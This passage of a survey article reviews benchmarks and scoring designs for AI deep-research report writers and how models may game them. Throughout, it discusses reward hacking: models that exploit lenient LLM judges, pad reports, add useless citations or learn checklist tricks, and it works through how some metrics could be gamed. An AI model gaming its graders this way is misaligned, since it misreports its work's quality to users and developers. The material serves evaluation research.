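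*K-Bench* (2026) reports that every model it tested on requests from scientists scored lower for scientific accuracy than for communication, by 1.11 points overall. Scores for honesty and calibration were among the highest, although graders noted overclaiming more often than any other fault.

### LiveResearchBench in 2025

The gaps were much wider in the 17 systems that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025. The test included GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 models, which newer models have since replaced. The open frameworks Open Deep Research and Deerflow+ ran on GPT-5 and would probably score differently on a current model. The table shows six of the systems. The average also includes a score for consistency.

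| System | Coverage | Presentation | Citation association | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Heavy Deep Research | 89.3 | 75.9 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 85.0 | 71.3 | 30.9 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 83.4 | 71.6 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Open Deep Research | 65.3 | 81.0 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| Deerflow+ | 61.6 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2 | 81.9 | 50.8 | 62.3 |

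Across all 17 systems, scores for coverage and citation association were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.07). Systems that covered more tended to score lower on presentation (−0.58). Length may explain part of this, because a longer report can cover more items but has more places for a spelling mistake or a misnumbered reference.

Grok-4 Heavy had the best coverage, but Wang and colleagues describe its depth as barely better than that of the baseline, Open Deep Research. They also report that only Deerflow+ and Gemini Deep Research beat the baseline, so Grok-4 Heavy may have done no better. They conclude that most of the systems were good at collecting and organising information but poor at analysing it.

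Claude 4 Sonnet's reports were neatly formatted but left many claims unsourced. The presentation score allows this because most of its citation rules check whether the existing references are in order.

Open Deep Research had the best average, but its market analysis reports averaged 91.9 citation errors each: 11.9 dead links, 11.6 links to irrelevant pages and 68.4 claims that the linked page did not support.

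GPT-5 made 65.0 errors per market report and Grok-4 Deep Research made 74.2. These counts favour systems that cite less, because the judge counts a claim with five citations as five unsupported claims if none of them backs it. Open Deep Research attached sources to more of its claims than Grok-4 did, so its higher error total on market reports doesn't show that its individual citations were less reliable. On wide information search tasks, Open Deep Research made fewer errors than Grok-4 (29.9 against 47.0).

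### Eight measures of grounding and balance

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned complaints from a user study into eight measures. In August 2025 they asked nine public search and research products 303 questions. They split each answer into statements and made two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources supported it. The ranges below cover the five deep research products.

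| Measure | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions without points on both sides | 55–95% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in the most confident tone | 0–20% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 12–88% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0–66% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 13–98% |
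| Source necessity | Share of listed sources in the smallest set that still covers every supported statement | 6–88% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 50–79% |
| Citation thoroughness | Correct citations as a share of all the correct ones possible | 9–88% |

Thoroughness is easy to game in principle. In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven statements and five sources, and a source supports a statement in ten of the possible pairings. The answer has seven citations, of which four are correct, so its accuracy is 57% (four of seven) and its thoroughness is 40% (four of ten). Citing all five sources after every statement would give 35 citations, raising thoroughness to 100% but lowering accuracy to 29%.

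GPT-5 Deep Research and YouChat were the only products with high thoroughness (87.5% and 83.5%), and they also had the highest accuracy (79.1% and 72.3%). Even so, 21% of GPT-5's citations and 28% of YouChat's did not support the statement they were attached to. Most of YouChat's citations were correct, but three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. It listed 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited.

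The paper's exact figures may not be reliable. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text, and the paper's headline range of 40 to 80% depends on the lower figure. Three of GPT-5's eight results are exactly 87.5% and a fourth is 12.5%, which may be a mistake. The judge's decisions about support correlated with those of human annotators at only 0.62.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also left out about 15% of the sources because they could not retrieve the pages. That is fair when a page is behind a paywall, but it means that a fabricated address does not lower a product's citation accuracy score. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13% of cited addresses are fabricated, and warns that citation support scores are too high if evaluators assume the links exist.

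The one-sided answers are hard to blame on the products alone. One debate question asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer that lists only reasons does what the user asked, although many readers would be better served by hearing the other side too. A product designed to follow instructions closely will score badly on this measure for reasons unrelated to gaming.

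### Gaps that open without retraining

Products differ in many ways, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Some audits instead ran the same model under different conditions and found large gaps between them without any retraining.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases. The team also tested two of the models with different limits on tool calls (single actions such as a web search). When the limit rose from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for working and relevant links stayed above 92%.

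Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Their scoring method may have added to it. When a passage had one citation at the end, they checked every uncited sentence before it against that source, so a report with longer passages between citations would fail more often. Either way, a score for working links would have missed the whole decline. (Both models now have successors, which may cope better.)

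Web search can also weaken a report's argument. Han and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without web access on DEER, their 2025 benchmark for reports. With access, its score for the reliability of its information rose from 2.27 to 6.92 out of 10, but its score for analysis fell from 5.70 to 5.14. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with a smaller fall in analysis. They suggest that a large amount of outside material can make the question and the structure of the argument less clear.

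All five deep research systems in DEER scored above 7 for format and style and below 5 for fulfilling the request. The models without search had a similar gap, so the difference may not mean that deep research systems favor presentation over substance. Formatting may be easier, or the criteria for it more lenient.

The most striking changes came after requests for revision. In a January 2026 study of five research agents, Chen and colleagues picked one checklist item that a draft had missed and had a language model phrase it as a user's request. They then scored the revised report on the whole checklist. The table gives averages over three sets of questions, with changes in points.

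| Agent | Requested additions made | Earlier items that lost marks | Change in coverage | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | −5.9 | −14.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | −10.1 | −19.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −8.5 | −6.9 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | −5.0 | not tested |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | +0.3 | −4.8 |

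The agents made the requested change nine times out of ten, but they also made about a third of the items already covered in the draft worse, which a user who checked only the requested change would have missed. Averaged over all kinds of feedback, including requests about format, the agents damaged 16 to 28% of the content they had covered. Neither more careful prompts nor a separate revision agent solved the problem.

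Sonar did worst when the feedback was only a general request to reflect on the report and revise it. Its citation support fell from 74% to 13% on average, while its presentation score rose by about four points. The model was the same throughout, and nothing in the request rewarded presentation over sources, although the two drafts alone would have looked like a clear case of gaming.

### Causes other than gaming

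Product design alone can produce large differences in scores. In *DRBench Pro*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 15.5 points higher for breadth and 6.3 higher for depth with the researchers' own search framework than with its maker's web search. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the framework searches only Wikipedia, which is also the source of the benchmark's checklists.

Agents that divide the work can lose citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such mistakes to the step where they occur. In one case, a research agent's note cited a 1992 letter to Berkshire shareholders, but the orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents, dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note. The finished report would lose points for an uncited claim even though the system had found the source.

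Auditors occasionally know how a system was trained. Tongyi's developers did not train it to cite sources, so Chen and colleagues left it out of their citation results. Including it would have produced a wide gap between its coverage and citation scores that was not caused by gaming. Deerflow+ is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues built it alongside their own benchmark. The original Deerflow listed its sources only at the end. Wang and colleagues added citations in the text and a step that matches each one to the reference list, and Deerflow+ then had the highest citation association of all the systems tested. The change suits the benchmark, but it also makes claims easier to check, so it is partly a real improvement.

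For most products, the gap between coverage and citation scores has several possible explanations. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the widest gap in the LiveResearchBench table, with 85.0 for coverage and 30.9 for citation association. Its training may have rewarded coverage more than citations, it may have been bad at keeping track of sources over a long search, or its designers may have preferred pages with fewer links. The scoring rule also contributed, since it counts uncited claims and o3 wrote some of the longest reports. GPT-5 drafted the checklists and was one of the two judges, which may have helped OpenAI's models on coverage.

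OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025, eight months before Wang and colleagues published LiveResearchBench, so it cannot have originally trained the system to score well on that benchmark's checklists. It may still have trained the system to score well on similar ones.

### What developers would have to disclose

The most useful evidence would be scores from copies of the model saved during training, on both the reward and a separate measure such as human fact-checking. If o3's coverage rose during training while its citation support fell, gaming would become a much more likely explanation. If its citation support was poor from the start and stayed poor, weak ability would be more likely.

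To interpret those curves, readers need to know what the reward contained, how its parts were weighted and which judge applied it. The developer would also have to disclose whether the benchmark's questions or checklists were in the training data, and how many versions of the product it tested before choosing one. Readers need the number of versions to judge how much of a high score is luck.

If context limits cause the gap, it should narrow when the agent reads less. Outsiders can test this when they control the number of searches, as Onweller and colleagues did. For a closed product, the developer would have to publish the limits on searches, on the text the model can hold at once and on report length. To show that a gap reflects the product's aims, the developer would also have to publish the agent's instructions, such as whether to cite every claim or only the main ones.

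Even correct citations may come from a one-sided search, and readers cannot tell from the report alone where the bias arose. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave two open models the same pools of medical studies in different orders. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. The average score of the studies the models read differed by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first. Correcting for this requires a log of each search, including the probabilities that the agent would open each document and that it would continue at each step. Developers have to record these probabilities while the agent is running, because nobody can recover them from the report.

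Commercial developers publish few of the records an audit would use, and Chen and colleagues note how little information is available about the proprietary agents in their study. For AI systems that do scientific research, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys which records developers release and proposes reporting requirements. For report writers, the training records matter most, because an outsider with access to a product can change the question, and sometimes the search budget, but cannot retrain the system with a different reward.

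## Trials of redesigned scores

Benchmark maintainers can change how they score a product, though not how its vendor trains it. Several groups have redesigned their scores, and a few have also trained models on the new scores. Training is the harder test, because a scoring rule that works on ordinary reports may fail after a model has optimised for it over hundreds of steps.

### Charging for length

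An early remedy for padding comes from TREC's question-answering track. In 2003 it began to include questions that asked for several facts about a person, organisation or term. Assessors listed the nuggets for each question and marked some as vital. Every nugget that an answer contained, vital or not, earned it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Text beyond the allowance lowered the answer's precision:

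precision = allowance / length (or 1 if the text is within its allowance)

recall = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets on the list

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β gives more weight to recall. TREC used 5 in 2003 and 3 in the following years.

Suppose the nine checklist questions for drafts A and B are all vital nuggets, and every sentence has 100 characters. The F scores below are out of 100.

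| Text | Length | Allowance | Precision | Recall | F (β = 1) | F (β = 3) | F (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 78% | 74 | 77 | 77 |
| Draft A plus two useful sentences | 1,200 | 900 | 75% | 100% | 86 | 97 | 99 |
| Draft B | 3,000 | 900 | 30% | 100% | 46 | 81 | 92 |

The 18 filler sentences lower the score at every setting, but by only 7 points when β is 5, compared with 40 when β is 1. Draft B still scores higher than draft A with either of TREC's settings. At those settings, a writer who doesn't know what is on the list can therefore gain by guessing widely, since two hits raise the score more than 18 misses lower it. A low β discourages guessing, but it also discourages explanation, because 100 characters is only about 20 words. A false sentence lowers the score no more than a true but irrelevant one, and the formula ignores links.

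TREC applied this score to finished answers. In the training experiments, the most similar measure was the reward that Ryu and colleagues built from coverage and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct. That reward worked much better than a weighted sum.

### Taking points off

*ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues (2025), gives some checklist items negative weights, so that a report loses points for faults such as sweeping statements without a source. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, use a formula of this kind for training:

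score = sum of (weight × mark) over all items / sum of the positive weights

Penalties count only in the numerator, so a bad enough answer can score below zero. ASearcher, a search agent in the comparison, scored −13.0 on HealthBench, which also has items that subtract points.

The wording of a penalty determines what it discourages. Suppose the nine-item checklist gains a three-point penalty for sweeping statements without a source, and the judge decides that one of draft A's unsourced claims is sweeping. The draft's score falls from 78% to 44%. Adding a plausible link to the claim restores the score to 78% unless the judge opens the link, so the penalty can reward useless links. Penalising claims that their source doesn't support would avoid this, but someone or something would have to read every source.

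Small penalties also had little effect in Ryu and colleagues' training experiment. A fixed list of penalties can cover only the faults its writer foresees.

### Checklists that change during training

A model trained on a fixed checklist can learn one trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, that earns points on thousands of questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by hiding a random part of each checklist at every training step. Within a step, all the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining items (at least three), so GRPO can still compare them.

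Hiding items at random scales all average leads between answers by the same factor, but it makes a lead that comes from one item vary more than an equal lead spread over several. Suppose two answers are each 4 points above their group's average, one from a single 4-point item and the other from four 1-point items. If every item has a 50% chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first leads by either 4 or 0, while the second usually leads by between 1 and 3. Training makes slower progress on a noisy signal, so narrow tricks should take longer to learn than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the method, not as a proven explanation.

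The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science checklists. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the largest model.

| Items hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
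|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, all three models peaked near step 200. By step 600, the model trained on full checklists had lost 21.5 points, and the one with half the items hidden had lost 16.4. Stopping the full-checklist run at its peak would have given a better model than either dropout run produced in its last 200 steps. But finding the peak requires some extra check, such as occasional grading by a reference judge, while dropout needs no extra calls to a judge.

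The medical gains are less certain. The largest was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2 with half the items hidden and 23.2 with none. When the researchers ran the same dropout setting again, the model scored 23.1. Nearly every other setting had only one run. The science results for the largest model are more convincing, because the gains are bigger and the two dropout rates gave consistent results.

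Near-duplicate items weaken the method, since a trick can still raise the score if one copy of an item remains. With three copies and a 50% chance of hiding each, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout raises that figure to 50% by grouping similarly worded items and hiding each group as a unit. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, but here too repeated runs gave conflicting results. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, and in the earlier pair Block Dropout was 1.1 points worse.

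Neither version improves a bad item. One training question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One of its 16 items requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Hiding these items half the time makes them a less reliable source of points, but meeting them still raises the score on average. Dropout also adds no penalty for length, and the experiments did not use reports with citations.

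Shao and colleagues rewrite the checklist instead. Their research agent, DR Tulu, has 8 billion parameters and writes cited reports. Its checklists change as follows:

1. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes a first set of items from the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent writes several reports on the question. The language model compares them, along with the searches behind them, and writes new items. Positive items reward useful findings that the checklist lacks, and negative items penalise bad habits.
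3. A judge scores the reports. Any added item on which they all score the same is deleted. Of the rest, the ones that separate the reports most remain, up to a fixed number.

The search makes items more specific. In one comparison, 56% of items written after a search stated concrete content, against 22% of those written from memory. A report can satisfy an item such as "discuss benchmarks" with an empty mention, but this is harder when the item names the benchmarks.

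The negative items can also penalise faults that nobody foresaw. When Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some of its reports contained irrelevant Python code. New items penalised the code, and it became less common. Other items penalise copying retrieved passages word for word. Such copying raises citation precision for the same reason as in the ALCE tests.

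DR Tulu's training also included a separate reward for citations that support relevant claims. This should give no credit for a useless link, but it can still reward a false claim if the cited source supports it. The main run used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps. When the researchers split a run into branches with and without it, both did about equally well on the benchmarks, so the checklists probably produced most of the improvement.

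Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI Deep Research's 64.9. Rewriting the checklists contributed little of this gain, since the average was at most 2 points lower without it, although the gap was widening as training continued. The benchmarks also rely on checklists and LLM judges, so some of the gain could come from gaming. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always score best on the benchmarks, and suggest that these models may have learned to exploit the training judge's preferences.

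On 47 expert-written questions about genetic disease, DR Tulu was competitive with much larger systems on how well sources supported its claims. It recovered fewer of the experts' facts than the systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini. Rewarding the model for well-supported claims could produce this pattern, but so could the model's small size.

The deletion rule can delete an item that would be useful later. If every report in a group is padded, an item against padding doesn't distinguish between them, so the rule deletes it from the checklist. GRPO could not have learned from the item at that step anyway, but the item will be missing when a shorter report appears, unless the language model writes it again.

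### Repairing a checklist before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for finding a checklist's weaknesses before any model trains on it. One language model writes a bad answer meant to satisfy every item. For example, a checklist for a question about the capital of France might require only that the answer name Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks. If a judge gives the answer full marks and a second judge confirms that it has a serious flaw, another model repairs the checklist. The method keeps the repair only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewer agrees that the other valid items are still there. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted repair.

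Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the checklists on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. On average, checklists written in one step picked the better answer in 70.1% of cases, and repaired checklists did so in 77.1%. The best rival method reached 74.0%. On one of the benchmarks, the average checklist grew only from 4.4 items to 4.7, so the gain came mainly from better items rather than more items. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answer.

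RubricArmor was also tested by training three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on checklists for 2,000 general chat questions. It gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, often by a small margin. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a rival method had a slightly higher uncorrected win rate (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor was ahead after a correction for answer length (33.6% against 31.9%), which suggests its gains depended less on padding. The comparison covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether a repaired checklist delays the point at which further training does harm.

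An attack counts only if the bad answer gets full marks. This excludes answers that miss one hard item but make up for it with many easy ones, which is how models gamed weighted sums in the training experiments. Repairs can also be narrow. A new checklist item about the continent would catch the answer that puts Paris in Asia, but not one that gets the river wrong. For a report on recent events, the judge that confirms flaws would need web search. Attacking a checklist of 71 items would also take far more work than attacking a checklist of five.

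### Scoring facts by their place in a tree

A count of checklist items gives the same score to a report that touches on many subjects and one that covers a few in detail. *DRBench Pro* distinguishes the two by arranging its items in a tree of linked facts from Wikipedia. Each question has ten main facts. Most of these have five facts beneath them, and most of those have five more, for an average of 306 facts per question. Agents see the question but not the tree.

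For any fact with others beneath it, let x be 1 if the report states the fact and 0 if it does not. Then

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the facts beneath)

depth = 0.25x + 0.75 × (weighted average depth of the facts beneath) × (0.75 + 0.25x)

The report's breadth is the plain average over the main facts. Its depth is a weighted average in which each fact counts twice as much as the next best-covered one. A fact with nothing beneath it scores x on both measures. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth.

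Suppose a tree has two main facts, each with two details beneath it. The three reports below each state two of the six facts.

| Facts stated | Simple count | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both main facts | 33% | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| One main fact and one of its details | 33% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| One detail under each main fact | 33% | 20% | 38% | 27% |

The third report does worst because it gives details without the facts that connect them to the subject.

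This kind of scoring matches expert judgement better than a simple count does. Three experts rated 72 reports, and the overall score had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.75 with their ratings, compared with 0.51 for the count. However, the agents that wrote these reports were working normally, not trying to game the score, and the formulas allow a report to score highly with few facts. In a full tree of 310 facts, a report could state each of the ten main facts, one fact beneath it and one beneath that. These 30 facts would give a breadth of 65%, a depth of 50% and an overall score of 57.0%, about the same as the 57.04% scored by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 16 agents tested. The ten main facts alone would score 39%, which is higher than the scores of four of the agents.

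To use this route, a writer has to know or guess which facts are in the tree. The questions give little help, since only 8 of 7,385 names from the trees appeared in the wording of the 24 questions checked. But the trees follow links between Wikipedia articles, so an agent that follows the same links may guess their contents more easily than those of an expert's private list.

Extra text and false claims never lower the score, though length alone doesn't guarantee a high one. Perplexity's reports averaged 8,987 words and scored 46.1%, while Grok 4.5's averaged 1,732 words and scored 51.0%. But when the researchers asked for about 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports nearly in half and lost 5.8 points.

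### Comparing reports and testing judges

Even a well-built checklist helps little in choosing between two reports that both meet its requirements. CompareDR, by Wu and colleagues, therefore compares reports in pairs as well as scoring each one on its own. The judge sees every pair in both orders. When a claim could change the verdict, a second model opens the cited page and searches further if necessary.

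The method agreed with a human reviewer's overall preference in 69 of 80 pairs. Asking the same judge which report was better matched the reviewer in 67, so the test can't show that the more elaborate method is an improvement. Agreement fell to 62 when only the separate scores for each report were used, which suggests that comparing the reports helps. Leaving the fact-checking results out of the scores did not change the number of agreements. The reviewer was a member of the project team, and a larger panel might have disagreed more often.

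Wu and colleagues also made three versions of each of 40 reports: one better than the original, one worse and one equally good. The edits mostly changed the analysis, synthesis and presentation while keeping the facts and topics. CompareDR detected 80% of the improvements but only 47.5% of the deteriorations. RACE detected 30% of the improvements and 50% of the deteriorations. These figures may be too high, because the researchers set the threshold for a tie using the same examples. A writer could therefore often put less effort into the argument without getting a lower score.

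Comparison is also a weak defence against gaming when all the reports share a fault, because the fault puts none of them at a disadvantage. It also uses a lot of tokens. The recorded evaluation used 688 million for 360 reports, or about 1.9 million per report. At that rate, grading 16 answers to one training question would take about 30 million tokens. Comparing a new system with two existing ones instead of six would cut the added token use by an estimated 64%, but the remainder is still a lot for a training reward.

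*Time to REFLECT* instead tests the judge before anyone relies on its scores. Even the best of 14 judges left the planted faults unpenalized more than half the time, similar to CompareDR's result on worsened reports. Developers can use such a test to avoid training on a judge that ignores an important fault, though the test doesn't repair the judge. Anyone trying to game the scores could also use it to learn which faults go unpenalized.

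A judge that passes a test on ordinary texts may still fail later in training. In the medical run without dropout, the gap between the training judge's score and the reference judge's grew from 29 points to 44 as training continued. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by accepting items it should have rejected. It wrongly accepted more than a third of items by the reference judge's standard. A developer would therefore need to repeat the test during training, on the model's latest answers.

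### Designs and faults

The table compares these designs with five from the earlier experiments. "Yes" means a design directly counters the fault, and "partly" means it counters only some forms of the fault or only weakens it. No single experiment has compared all the designs, so the entries are judgements based on each design's rules and results. The table omits REFLECT because it tests judges and does not change a score. Every design with a "yes" was tested only on fixed texts, perhaps because training exposes weaknesses that fixed texts do not.

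| Design | Padding | Empty mentions | Useless links | False but cited claims | Polish | Leaked criteria | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length allowance | partly | no | no | no | no | no | on fixed texts |
| Negative criteria | partly | no | no | partly | no | no | in training |
| Rubric Dropout | no | partly | no | no | partly | no | in training |
| DR Tulu's changing checklists and citation reward | partly | partly | partly | no | no | partly | in training |
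| RubricArmor | partly | partly | no | partly | partly | no | in training |
| DRBench Pro | no | partly | no | no | yes | partly | on fixed texts |
| CompareDR | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | on fixed texts |
| CORE | yes | no | no | no | no | no | on fixed texts |
| DREAM | no | no | yes | partly | partly | no | on fixed texts |
| Blind evaluation | no | no | no | no | no | yes | on fixed texts |
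| ProRubric | partly | partly | no | no | no | no | in training |
| Factual precision with a relevance reward | partly | no | no | partly | no | no | in training |
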